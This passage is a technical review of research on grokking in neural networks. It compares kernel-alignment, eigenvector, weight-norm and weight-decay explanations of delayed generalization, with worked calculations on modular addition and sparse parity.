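Liu and colleagues call enlarging the initial weights "a bit artificial" and found that raw digit images are already close to an optimal representation, so the task requires little feature learning. Kumar and colleagues count MNIST as support for the lazy-to-rich account because they could remove the delay by reducing the output scale without changing the initial weight norm. The diagnosis by Chou and colleagues weakens that support. Removing the delay by reducing the output scale does not show that, in the original setup, the delay ended because the features improved.

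The MNIST run still counts as grokking if the term refers to the accuracy curves, because test performance improved long after the network had fitted its training data. Chou and colleagues dispute only the cause of the delay.

### Does this contradict the lazy-to-rich account?

Chou and colleagues say their results contradict the lazy-to-rich account. The results do contradict a strict reading of that account, because representation learning began before grokking onset. The early alignment gap also contradicts the idea that the permutation MLP memorized the training data with fixed features.

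Kumar and colleagues also describe grokking more broadly, as the result of delayed feature learning whose rate depends on the output scale. In this weaker version of their account, features can change throughout training, as long as they change too slowly at first for the network to generalize. Chou and colleagues' own summary, that representation learning is slow but not absent before onset, fits this version quite well.

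The appendix describes the output scale inconsistently, which makes the comparison confusing. It first describes a large output scale as pushing the network into the rich regime and tending to produce grokking. By the usual convention, a large scale makes training lazy, and a later part of the appendix follows that convention. The settings fit it too, since five of the six controls on the algorithmic tasks have a smaller scale than the corresponding grokking runs. The slip doesn't affect the measurements, but a reader who took it literally would conclude that the grokking networks, rather than the controls, started in the rich regime.

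Neither label can be applied reliably without measuring the features. Most of these networks use AdamW, and Singh and colleagues found that with AdamW the effect of the output scale can reverse depending on the learning-rate rule. Chou and colleagues divide the learning rate by the output scale. For the modular addition MLP, they also changed the base learning rate, and the control's learning rate was 20 times that of the grokking run.

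The weaker reading is also harder to test, because almost any gradual change in the features fits it. The shares of the fall in critical dimension don't establish that feature learning was slow before onset. If onset came after a tenth of the epochs and 20% of the fall had already happened, the features would have changed more than twice as fast before onset as after it. A better test would compare how fast test features improve in a grokking run and in a control with the same data and learning rate. If the weaker reading is right, they should improve more slowly in the grokking run during memorization. If they improved equally fast in both, slow feature learning could not explain the delay.

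## Which directions of the kernel change as the network generalizes?

Alignment and critical dimension each reduce the features to one number, which can improve without our being able to tell from it what the kernel now represents. The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix give more specific information. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs that the network learns at a speed proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue.

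With unit eigenvectors uᵢ, eigenvalues λᵢ and n labels of ±1, kernel-target alignment is

A = Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ · y)² / (n √(Σᵢ λᵢ²))

Kernels with different leading eigenvectors can have the same alignment A. In the four-point example, suppose the kernel has eigenvalue 3 along the labels y, 4 along the wrong grouping z and zero elsewhere. Its alignment is 3/5, or 0.6, and its leading eigenvector is z. If the eigenvalues are instead 3 along y and 2.83 along both z and q, the alignment is still 0.6, but the leading eigenvector is y.

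If we already know which features a task requires, we can check whether the leading eigenvectors contain them. Write the features as unit vectors fⱼ over the same inputs, all orthogonal to one another. The subspace overlap is

Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · fⱼ)²

where i runs over a chosen block of eigenvectors. Each feature adds a number between 0 and 1, the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by the block. An overlap of 28 with a family of 28 features means that the block contains all of them.

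The measure compares whole blocks because eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are not unique. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency often share an eigenvalue, and a computer may return any two perpendicular mixtures of them. Neither mixture has to match the original sine or cosine, but together they span the same space as the original pair.

### Fourier features in modular addition

The Fourier features of the first input, a, are the waves cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). For p = 29, there are 28 of these features, two for each frequency k from 1 to 14. Higher frequencies repeat the same waves. The second input b, the sum a + b and the difference a − b also have 28 features each.

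Lin studied a quadratic network of the same form as that of Mohamadi and colleagues. Andrey Gromov had already worked out how such a network can solve the task. A hidden unit with frequency k receives cos A + cos B, where A = 2πka/p + φ and B = 2πkb/p + ψ, and squares it:

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Squaring therefore turns waves in the separate inputs into waves in their sum and difference. The unit's output weight for the answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ). Multiplying this by cos(A + B) produces the term ½ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), in which the phases φ and ψ cancel. This term adds up over many units, while the others average out because their phases vary from unit to unit. The sum is largest when c is the correct remainder.

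### What the kernel contains at the start

Lin's network had 512 hidden units and trained on 70% of the 841 pairs for p = 29, with squared loss and AdamW. After training, its kernel had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, each followed by a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. The block with the larger eigenvalues contained the features of the separate inputs. Its overlap with one family of these features was 27.54 out of 28. This block was already present at initialization.

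In a very wide network with independent random weights, the hidden layer's contribution to the kernel of one output is on average proportional to (x · x′)². The inner product x · x′ counts the symbols that two pairs share in the same position, so its square is 4 for a pair with itself, 1 for pairs that share one symbol and 0 otherwise. When the matrix of these squares acts on a function of a that averages to zero, the pair itself contributes 4 times the function's value, the 28 other pairs with the same a contribute 28 times that value, and the other pairs with the same b contribute −1 times it, so the eigenvalue is 31. For a function of a + b that averages to zero, the same count gives an eigenvalue of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2.

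The 28 independent functions of a and 28 of b give 56 eigenvectors with eigenvalue 31. The constant function has eigenvalue 60, and the remaining 784 directions have eigenvalue 2. With Gaussian weights, the readout layer adds only a constant and another multiple of the same matrix, so the ratio of 31 to 2 also holds for the full kernel.

The calculation casts doubt on Lin's suggestion that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of Fourier features from its initial kernel. The initial block contains every zero-average function of a single input, and Fourier waves are only one way to describe that space. A network that later used quite different functions of a and b would have started with the same block.

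The initial kernel is badly suited to the labels, though. The label for each answer depends only on a + b, so apart from a constant it lies in the directions with eigenvalue 2. The labels use only 28 of these 784 directions, and the kernel gives them no more weight than the other 756.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much this kind of mismatch matters by replacing the labels in their polynomial regression task with the 1st, 70th or 100th eigenvector of the initial kernel, ranked by decreasing eigenvalue. The network grokked with intermediate eigenvectors as labels, without any change to the output scale. Their explanation is that a linearized network does poorly on such labels, while the full network still has enough data to learn features that reduce the test loss.

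### When the sum features appear

In Lin's trained network, the other block of 56 eigenvectors contained the sum features, with an overlap of 26.53 out of 28. By comparison, 56 directions chosen at random from the 784 that had eigenvalue 2 at initialization would have an overlap of 2 on average. Training had therefore strengthened almost all of the sum features relative to the rest.

Test accuracy rose between epochs 75 and 100. The overlap with the sum features rose smoothly and fastest near onset, so it must have started rising before then. If the curve were a symmetric S, half of the gain would come before its steepest point. This early rise agrees with *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which describes grokking as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes unneeded frequencies from an imperfect Fourier representation.

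The eigenvalues changed more abruptly than the eigenvectors. In the first version of the paper, Lin reported that the drop in eigenvalues after the sum-and-difference block was absent before grokking and appeared at the transition, while the eigenvectors changed smoothly throughout. A researcher who looked only for this drop would therefore date the kernel's change later than one who tracked the overlap.

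The early rise in overlap could partly reflect memorization if the eigenvectors cover training and test pairs together. Suppose a network has learned the sum features only on the training pairs. A sum wave with its test values set to zero has a squared cosine of about 0.7 with the full wave, because 70% of the pairs are in the training set. The overlap could therefore reach about 19.6 out of 28 without any generalization. The final value of 26.53 is well above this limit, but values before onset may not be. Computing the overlap on test pairs alone would remove the ambiguity.

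A large eigenvalue also does not prove that the network uses a feature. The block with the sum features also contained features of the difference a − b, even though the answer does not depend on a − b. Squaring produces both sum and difference waves, and the readout then cancels the difference waves.

### Why would task directions grow?

Pracher and colleagues offer a theory of why training should strengthen the useful directions. They follow a single Fourier direction u. Let Λ = uᵀKu be the kernel's strength along it, σ the network's error along it and λ the weight decay in suitable units. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, they derive approximately

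dΛ/dt = −aσ − 2λΛ

The coefficient a describes how strongly an error along u changes the kernel along u. After the training fit, weight decay keeps the output slightly below its target, so σ is negative and the first term is positive if a is positive. This growth competes with the shrinkage from weight decay. If the labels have a component y along u, Λ settles at

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay)

If y is zero, Λ* is also zero, so the theory predicts that directions unrelated to the labels disappear from the kernel.

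The difference features in Lin's network do not fit this prediction, because the labels have no component along them. The theory treats each direction independently, but in a squaring network the same hidden units produce both the sum and difference waves. Lin's activation and optimizer also differ from those in the theory, so the mismatch limits how far the theory extends but doesn't refute it.

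Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant. They fitted the theory to results for p = 23, inferring the values of Λ from which combinations of learning rate and weight decay led to grokking. The fitted strength was 0.92818 at the start of the slow phase, and the strength needed to generalize was 0.92849, an increase of 0.03%. They caution that these effective values do not determine how much the kernel actually grew. The good fit therefore supports the predicted dependence on learning rate and weight decay, but is not evidence that the kernel grew substantially along the task directions.

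They have more direct evidence from their network for addition modulo 97, whose label-averaged kernel kept changing after the network had fit the training data. They computed the kernel's eigenvectors at nine checkpoints and tracked four of the leading ones. During this period, these eigenvectors turned into waves over the 97 answers and kept sharpening. The kernel itself also became more periodic, which means that some frequencies gained on others. The waves alone would not show this, because any kernel that depends only on the difference between two answers has waves as eigenvectors, even if it favors no frequency. These results come from a single run, and averaging by label hides any structure that varies among inputs with the same answer, including features of the individual numbers being added.

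### The transformer's few frequencies

Lin repeated the analysis on a one-layer transformer, which relied on only a few key frequencies. These varied with the random seed, so Lin had to identify them separately for each run. The main run had two key frequencies.

The layerwise kernels represented different features. The leading eigenvectors for the attention layer and the input side of the feed-forward block overlapped mainly with features of the separate inputs. Those for the unembedding matrix, the transformer's readout, overlapped with the sum features by 3.97 out of 4. This overlap rose smoothly, and it rose fastest around onset.

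Lin trained four more transformers for 4,000 epochs each. Their final overlaps with the sum features, measured in the unembedding kernel, were:

| Key frequencies | Test accuracy | Overlap with sum features | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 80.1% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 71.0% |
| 4 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 54.5% |

The overlap with a control family was between 0.12 and 0.26. The runs with higher test accuracy also had a higher share of the maximum overlap, as we would expect if the sum features are responsible for generalization. However, there were only four runs, and the number of frequencies also varied.

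The unembedding kernel is the last-layer kernel, whose label alignment Chou and colleagues measured. Its entries are inner products of the final features, so its eigenvectors are the directions that principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to find the main patterns of variation in data, would find without subtracting the mean. For this layer, analyzing the activations would therefore have found the same sum features without any gradients. The same is true of the feed-forward block's output matrix, whose kernel depends on the inputs only through the hidden activations. The tangent kernel adds more information beyond the activations in earlier layers, where the effect of a weight change also depends on the later layers.

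### Sparse parity

On sparse parity, Sanguino Baustiste and colleagues found that the kernel's leading eigenfunctions were spurious during overfitting and came to focus on the predictive input features as delayed generalization began.

At initialization, the kernel of a very wide fully connected network with Gaussian weights is symmetric across input positions, so it does not favor the predictive bits. In the version of the task with 40 positions and three predictive bits, all 40 single-bit functions have the same eigenvalue. An eigenvector with that eigenvalue could be any mixture of these functions, and on average only 3/40 of its squared length would lie on the three predictive bits. The possible products of three bits also share one eigenvalue, so the eigenvalues do not distinguish the correct product from the others. With a finite sample, the mixtures are determined by chance correlations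 between inputs, which are unrelated to the labels.

Eigenvectors can also reveal progress that label alignment would miss. Suppose a kernel comes to represent the three predictive bits individually, but not their product. Each bit alone is uncorrelated with the label, so over all inputs these directions add nothing to the numerator of alignment. Yet the network has solved most of the problem, because three bits have only eight combinations. With 1,200 training examples, each combination appears about 150 times, so even a lookup table over these bits would generalize. A measure of overlap with the individual bits would detect this progress, but only if the researcher already knew which three bits were predictive.

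### Do we need to know the features in advance?

For Lin's fully connected network, the 28 sum waves span every zero-average function of the answer, so an overlap of 26.53 means that the leading eigenvectors capture almost all of that space. Any other 28 orthogonal functions that span the same space would give the same number, and they can be constructed from the labels without knowing that the network uses waves. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the kernel distinguishes the answers, but it can't show that the kernel does so with Fourier features in particular.

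Measuring overlap for the transformer requires more prior knowledge. Lin found its key frequencies from the trained network, so the curve of overlap with those frequencies can be computed only after training. During training, one could instead measure the overlap with all functions of the answer. This would show whether the leading eigenvectors were becoming useful, but not which frequencies the network would use.

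The timing evidence also comes from very small networks and few runs. Lin found the same two-block structure in the kernel's spectrum for p = 19, 23 and 31, with blocks of 36, 44 and 60 eigenvectors, but this check did not cover when the overlap rises.

In the revised paper, Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model. The features were grammatical categories, such as nouns and past-tense verbs, which a separate program had labeled. Lin took the 25 leading eigenvectors from each of the model's 18 layers, used half of the data to choose the best match for each category and tested it on the other half. The kernel's eigenvectors did better than the same number of PCA directions on 13 of 14 categories. So the method can find meaningful features outside arithmetic, but Lin still needed labels to recognize them. Lin analyzed only the finished model, so the experiment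 doesn't show when those features formed.

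## How do kernel measures differ from weight norms?

Two well-known explanations of grokking rely on the weight norm, which is the length of the vector of all parameters. It is much simpler than the kernel, and measuring it at every step takes very little compute. If it captured the change that leads to generalization, researchers would have little reason to compute a kernel.

### Explanations based on the norm

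Liu and colleagues asked how well a network can do at each norm. For a given norm, they searched for the weights of that length with the lowest training loss, then recorded the training and test loss of the result. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones. Test loss was lowest near a particular norm, w_c, and higher on both sides. A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c therefore soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data but generalizes badly. With weight decay γ, its norm then shrinks as w₀e^(−γt) and reaches w_c after a time of about

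ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

They checked this on a small network trained to imitate another network, with initial weights twice the usual size. The number of steps to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the number to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it. They also nearly eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task by holding the norm at a small fixed value. The network learned to generalize in those runs while its norm stayed constant, so the norm can control the delay without being a measure of the network's progress.

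*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of circuit, or internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one but is more efficient, meaning it produces larger outputs from the same weight norm. Cross-entropy loss favors larger outputs and weight decay penalizes larger weights, so training gradually shifts weight norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

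A memorizing circuit needs more norm for each extra example, while a generalizing circuit does not, so there should be a critical dataset size below which memorizing is more efficient. Varma and colleagues used this to predict two new effects and then found both. When they further trained a network that had grokked on a dataset below the critical size, its test accuracy became poor again. Near the critical size, a network improved late but reached only 83% test accuracy. The lazy-to-rich account describes how a network leaves its initial kernel, and it does not obviously explain the return to poor accuracy.

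### Grokking while the norm rises

Kumar and colleagues gave counterexamples to both explanations. Their polynomial regression model groks without weight decay while its norm rises, and so does a network with 100 hidden units that learns addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent on squared loss. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same for modular arithmetic with the Adam optimizer, where the norm rose continuously in networks that later generalized. Liu and colleagues themselves observed grokking without weight decay on a dataset of molecules, and attributed it to some implicit form of regularization.

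We should in fact expect the norm to rise without weight decay, whether or not the network generalizes. Call a network homogeneous of degree L if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. Differentiating f(cw, x) = c^L f(w, x) with respect to c, at c = 1, gives w · ∇f = Lf. For gradient descent with very small steps on the loss ½ Σᵢ (fᵢ − yᵢ)², with weight decay λ, it follows that

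d‖w‖²/dt = 2L Σᵢ fᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ) − 2λ‖w‖²

The sum is positive when the outputs lie between zero and the labels, so without weight decay the norm rises as the network fits its training data. The sum doesn't depend on test inputs, so a network learning addition and one memorizing random labels gain norm at the same rate whenever their training outputs miss the labels by the same amounts.

With cross-entropy loss, each example instead contributes the correct answer's score minus the average of all the scores, weighted by their predicted probabilities. This difference is positive for every correctly classified example, so once training accuracy is perfect, the norm rises for as long as training continues. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues trained a ReLU network on modular addition with cross-entropy loss, no weight decay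 and a learning rate that grew as the loss fell. Test accuracy climbed from near zero to 100%, but only between training times of about 10¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

These runs show that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm, which rules out the mechanism proposed by Liu and colleagues as a general explanation. They are weaker evidence against the account of Varma and colleagues, who present their conditions as sufficient for grokking and assume some weight decay. Varma and colleagues also define efficiency by comparing the norms that two circuits need to reach the same loss, whereas Kumar and colleagues compare a network's final norm with its earlier norm. In Kumar and colleagues' modular addition run, training loss was still falling after training accuracy became perfect. A network that had reached the same final loss by memorizing might have needed an even larger norm.

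### What rescaling the weights does to the kernel

Differentiating f(cw, x) = c^L f(w, x) with respect to w gives ∇f(cw, x) = c^(L−1) ∇f(w, x). The kernel is a product of two gradients, so

K(cw) = c^(2L−2) K(w)

The quadratic network for modular addition has L = 3 because its output is linear in the output weights and quadratic in the hidden weights, so its kernel grows with the fourth power of the weights' scale. If all the weights grow by 10% without changing direction, the relative Frobenius distance from the initial kernel is 0.46. If they double, it is 15, and if they shrink, it cannot exceed 1. The cosine distance and the alignment with the labels do not change in any of these cases.

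If the weights grew 7.3-fold without changing direction, the curve in Mohamadi and colleagues' unnormalized plot would reach the top of its axis, assuming the initial kernel has a norm of 21, as estimated earlier. Dividing the kernel by ‖w‖^(2L−2) removes this effect, because the resulting matrix depends only on the direction of the weights.

Cosine distance and alignment still change when norm moves from one layer to another. An example is a two-layer linear network f(x) = v · Wx with four inputs, each along its own coordinate axis. Here v has length 1 and WᵀW = I + yyᵀ, where y is the vector of labels from the four-point example. The gradients with respect to v contribute WᵀW to the kernel, and those with respect to W contribute ‖v‖²I, so K = 2I + yyᵀ. Its uncentered alignment with the labels is 0.866.

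Dividing W by √8 and multiplying v by √8 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The total weight norm also stays the same, because the squared norms of the two layers change from 8 and 1 to 1 and 8. But the kernel becomes 8.125I + 0.125yyᵀ. Its alignment falls to 0.523, and its cosine distance from the old kernel is 0.12.

The hidden features have only shrunk, and their similarities have the same pattern as before. A change in the full tangent kernel therefore does not prove feature learning, even when the measure ignores overall scale. The last-layer kernel avoids this problem because it is WᵀW, so its alignment does not change. Recording each layer's norm separately would also reveal the shift.

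### When the norm falls but the kernel keeps its shape

In the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, training starts from large weights αθ, where θ is a fixed vector, and stays lazy until about time (1/λ) log α. For most of that time the weights are approximately αe^(−λt)θ, so their norm falls a long way while their direction barely changes. To see why, write them as αe^(−λt)(θ + δ). If the output at θ is zero, then

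f(x) ≈ (αe^(−λt))^L ∇f(θ, x) · δ

While the factor in front is large, a tiny turn δ is enough to fit the labels. As weight decay reduces the factor, the network needs a larger turn to produce the same outputs. Eventually the turn is too large for the linear approximation to hold, and the lazy phase ends.

For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, log α is 4.6, so the transition comes near time 4,600. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.002 the transition would come at about 2.3 million steps. The table shows how a network with L = 3 changes before then.

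| Time | Size of the weights, as a multiple of θ | Kernel size relative to the start | Relative Frobenius distance | Bound on the turn δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 0.018 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |
| 2,303 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.025 |
| 3,528 | 2.9 | 0.0000007 | 1.0000 | 1 |

The bound in the last column comes from the proof and omits a constant factor that depends on the network and the data. Halfway to the transition, the kernel has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its initial size and its relative Frobenius distance is almost 1, but the weights have hardly changed direction. The guarantee ends before time 4,600 because at finite α the proof subtracts (1/L) log log(α^(2L−2)/λ) from log α. In this example, it ends at about time 3,500, up to another unknown constant.

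The theorem requires the output to be a smooth, homogeneous function of the weights, which is true of the quadratic network but not of ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink. The initial output must be zero, which can be arranged by setting the output weights to zero. The initial gradients must be able to separate the training classes or, for regression, be linearly independent. Training must follow the gradient in infinitesimal steps, and the network must have a single output per example. Finally, λ must shrink as a power of α as α grows. The values α = 100 and λ = 0.001 fit λ = α^(−1.5), but a single pair of values always fits some power, so the theorem can't guarantee anything about this particular case.

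The starting point for α is also arbitrary, because θ could be any vector. The firmer prediction is that multiplying the initial weights by 100 adds about 4.6/λ to the delay. Lyu and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by training a ReLU network, which the theorem doesn't cover, on addition modulo 97. With standard initial weights, training accuracy was perfect within a million steps and test accuracy jumped at around ten million. Larger initial weights and smaller weight decay both delayed the jump. For their settings, the formula predicts that initial weights 100 times larger would add about 23 million steps.

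In this theory, the norm does tell us roughly when the lazy phase ends. Lyu and colleagues put the end at the point where the norm has fallen to the order of (log 1/λ)^(1/L). But the norm does not tell us whether the network will then generalize. They demonstrate this with a simple linear classifier,

f(x) = Σₖ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ

whose tangent kernel is 4 Σₖ (uₖ² + vₖ²) xₖxₖ′. All the weights start equal, so the kernel begins as an ordinary inner product. In one task the inputs are 100,000 random signs and only three of them determine the label. After training on 256 examples, the classifier first fit the training set without generalizing and later jumped to 100% test accuracy.

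We can calculate how such a jump changes the kernel if we assume that the final weights are equal on the three relevant coordinates and zero elsewhere. Over all inputs, the uncentered alignment rises from 0.0024 to 0.43, and the cosine distance from the initial kernel reaches 0.99. Almost all of this change happens around the transition, after most of the decline in the norm.

In another task, the two classes lie far apart along a single random direction, so the initial kernel already suits the labels. The same kind of network reached 100% test accuracy early, but much later its accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call misgrokking. Weight decay shrinks the weights in the same way in both tasks, so the norm alone can't show whether test accuracy will rise or collapse. The initial kernel's alignment with the labels can at least show whether it suits the task.

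### How the norm and the kernel affect each other

The kernel partly determines how much norm a network gains while it memorizes. For a homogeneous network with zero initial output and no weight decay, combining the equation for d‖w‖²/dt with the exponential decay of the training errors gives

‖w‖² − ‖w₀‖² ≈ L yᵀK₀⁻¹y

Near the lazy limit, this is L times the squared distance the weights move. In modular addition, the initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 31 for functions of one input and 2 for functions of the sum, so lazily fitting a full table of sums would increase the squared norm about 15 times as much as fitting an equally large function of one input. A large increase in the norm during memorization may therefore be a sign that the initial kernel suits the task badly.

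The norm account of Varma and colleagues also implies a change in the kernel. They illustrate their account with a simulation built from two fixed lookup tables, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Each table's strength is the product of two trainable numbers. The kernel with respect to these numbers is a sum of two parts, one per table, each weighted by the sum of the squares of that table's two numbers. The memorizing part dominates at first, and the generalizing part dominates after grokking. In this simulation, the kernel changes shape because norm moves from one table to the other. The total norm falls during this change but does not show which table gained norm.

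Weight decay can also change the kernel K directly. Kumar and colleagues cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) that under weight decay the tangent kernel keeps evolving, at a rate proportional to the decay parameter λ. They use this to explain why stronger weight decay shortens the delay. But in a homogeneous network, weight decay acting alone changes the kernel at the rate −2(L − 1)λK, which shrinks every entry by the same proportion. The kernel can therefore change at a rate proportional to λ without any feature learning. In the theorem of Lyu and colleagues, weight decay ends the lazy phase only indirectly, by shrinking the weights until their direction has to change.

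Shrinking the weights is equivalent to reducing the output scale, since multiplying all the weights in an L-layer network by c has the same effect on the output as multiplying the scale by c^L. Kumar and colleagues found that, in a two-layer network on the polynomial task, the relative movement of the weights and the final test loss depended mainly on σ²α, as expected for L = 2. Here σ is the size of the initial weights and α is the output scale.

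This equivalence weakens the lazy-training explanation of their transformer experiment, in which stronger weight decay removed the delay and a larger output scale restored it. Weight norms can also explain this result. With a larger output scale, the generalizing solution needs smaller weights, so w_c falls and weight decay takes longer to bring the norm down to it. Plotting the norm and the cosine kernel distance for all three runs would be a better test.

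### The weight-decay clock

The timing of grokking also doesn't show whether the kernel changed, because a model whose kernel never changes can follow the same law. Kim (2026) derives this law in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* for models that are linear in their parameters and trained by gradient descent with momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step over into the next.

Kim divides the possible changes to the weights into three groups: those that affect training outputs, those that affect only outputs on unseen inputs, and those that affect no outputs at all. Once the model has fitted its training data, weight decay is the only force on the weights in the last two groups. It shrinks them by a factor of e every (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. The number of steps until the error from the second group becomes small is therefore proportional to

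(1 − β)/(ηλ)

with a logarithmic factor for its initial size.

In Kim's example with 60 weights, 8 dimensions affect training outputs, 12 affect only outputs on unseen inputs, and 40 affect nothing. So 40 of the 52 dimensions in which the weights shrink slowly have no effect on generalization, but the total norm includes them all. Separating them requires the gradients on both training and unseen inputs, which are also needed to compute the tangent kernel. By rescaling the weights in only the 12 dimensions that affect generalization alone, Kim could lengthen or shorten the delay without changing the training outputs beyond rounding error.

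Kim then tested the law on a quadratic network that learned addition modulo 17 from 158 of the 289 pairs, starting from weights five times the standard size. In the main run, training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps and test accuracy reached 90% after about 10,500. Kim also tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90% test accuracy in the time allowed, the number of steps grew as the 1.01 power of (1 − β)/(ηλ), very close to the predicted power of 1. All the runs used the same initial weights and training pairs, so this result may depend on that choice.

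The kernel in this network seems to change. At step 2,000, after the network had fit the training data but before test accuracy rose, Kim computed the gradients on the training pairs and on 120 unseen pairs. These gradients define the part of the weights that affects only unseen outputs. If the gradients had kept their directions, this part would have shrunk at the rate set by weight decay, a predicted 0.0006 per step. The test loss approached its final level at close to that rate (0.00045 per step), but this part of the weights shrank several times more slowly. Kim concludes that the gradients rotated substantially during grokking, which suggests continued feature learning.

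Kim inferred this rotation from the mismatch in rates and did not compare the gradients at two checkpoints. Shrinking all the weights equally cannot explain the rotation, because it changes the length of every gradient but not its direction. A change in the ratio of the two layers' norms could explain some of it, because that rotates the gradients even if the hidden features keep their pattern. In this network, weight decay gradually moves that ratio toward a fixed value. The cosine distance between the last-layer kernels at step 2,000 and at the end of the run would measure how much the features themselves had changed.

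Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, track a different scale-free quantity, the stable rank of a matrix. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it measures roughly how many directions the matrix uses. In ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 113 with five strengths of weight decay, the stable rank fell late in training, alongside the test loss. Rescaling a matrix does not change its stable rank, so the fall is evidence of a structural change that a smaller norm alone could not produce.

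Tan and colleagues attribute the fall in stable rank to weight decay, which in a deep linear network acts as a penalty on the singular values of the product of the layers. Their equation, in which smaller singular values shrink proportionally faster, describes gradient descent on the product itself. In practice, gradient descent acts on the separate layers, where weight decay alone shrinks all the singular values of the product by the same factor and leaves the stable rank unchanged. The stable rank then falls only because the training data keep some directions strong while the others decay. Tan and colleagues did not track the tangent kernel, so their experiment does not show whether it changed at the same time as the stable rank.

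## Does kernel change forecast the jump or only accompany it?

In several of the experiments above, the kernel or the features changed before test accuracy rose. Someone watching a network on the plateau might hope to use such a change to tell whether it is about to generalize. A forecasting signal should pass three tests:

- Lead: it crosses a threshold before test accuracy rises, and the researcher chose the threshold before seeing the run.
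- False alarms: it stays below the threshold in runs that never generalize, and in runs where test performance improves without a delay.
- Intervention: altering the signal, and as little else as possible, alters when test accuracy rises.

A signal that passes only the first two tests can still be a good forecast, just as a falling barometer forecasts rain without causing it. Testing the lazy-to-rich hypothesis also requires the intervention test, because under that hypothesis the kernel's change causes the improvement.

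The threshold has to be chosen before looking at the runs, because any steadily rising curve crosses some level before the jump. Avoiding false alarms matters just as much. Perfect training accuracy precedes the jump in every grokking run by definition, but it also occurs in networks that never generalize. If a signal gives no false alarms in three runs that never generalize, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 such runs without a false alarm.

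Kernel alignment also has a drawback whichever inputs are used. Measuring it on test inputs requires their labels, and with those labels one could already compute the test loss. On training inputs, alignment can rise because the network is memorizing. Chou and colleagues saw such a rise in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with some labels deliberately wrong. Late in training, while test accuracy was recovering from a dip, the last-layer kernel became more aligned with the wrong labels than with the correct ones.

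### How accuracy can create an apparent lead

The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong score, so the network is right when the margin is positive. Suppose the margins of the test examples are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5 and mean −3 + 0.06t at time t. The network then improves at a constant rate. The table also gives the average cross-entropy loss, assuming two classes.

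| Time | Mean margin | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.0% | 3.05 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 0.1% | 1.72 |
| 40 | −0.6 | 12% | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0 | 50% | 0.72 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 75 | 1.5 | 99.9% | 0.22 |

Accuracy passes 5% at about t = 36. By then, a kernel measure that rose exactly in step with the mean margin would have completed 48% of its change up to t = 75. On a plot, it would seem to rise well before accuracy, even though it never changes before the network's outputs do. The 48% is near the top of the 5–50% range that Chou and colleagues found for critical dimension on test inputs.

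The size of the apparent lead also depends on how similar the test examples are to one another. If the kernel changes in the same way but the standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 0.5, accuracy passes 5% only at about t = 47, when the same measure has made 63% of its change.

A measure that only accompanies the margin can still help forecast the jump. At t = 25 the mean margin is −1.5 and rising by 0.06 per unit of time, so extrapolating in a straight line correctly predicts that half the test examples will be right at t = 50. But this prediction doesn't require a kernel, since the test loss has already fallen by 44% by t = 25. A kernel measure is useful here only if it changes while the test loss does not, or if it predicts the jump better than the test loss does.

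### A kernel that aligns while the loss is still high

A clear case of the kernel moving well before the loss comes from outside standard grokking experiments. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They first whitened the 1,000 images, rescaling the data so that it varied equally in every direction. In what they call silent alignment, the kernel's alignment with the labels rose and settled at about t = 50, before the loss and the kernel's overall size began to change at about t = 300.

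The mechanism is easiest to follow in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a · Wx, whose initial weights have a small scale σ. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (Wx) · (Wx′) + |a|² x · x′

Let the target be s(β · x), where β has length 1 and s is the strength of the signal. While the outputs are close to zero, the errors are practically equal to the labels, and gradient descent on whitened data gives

da/dt ≈ sWβ and dW/dt ≈ s aβᵀ

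The vectors a and Wβ therefore feed each other's growth and increase roughly as e^(st), while the rest of W stays about the same. After a few multiples of 1/s, the kernel is approximately proportional to x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′), so it has already picked out the right direction. The output is a product of two layers that are both still tiny, so the loss has hardly moved. It falls only at about

t = log(s/σ²) / (2s)

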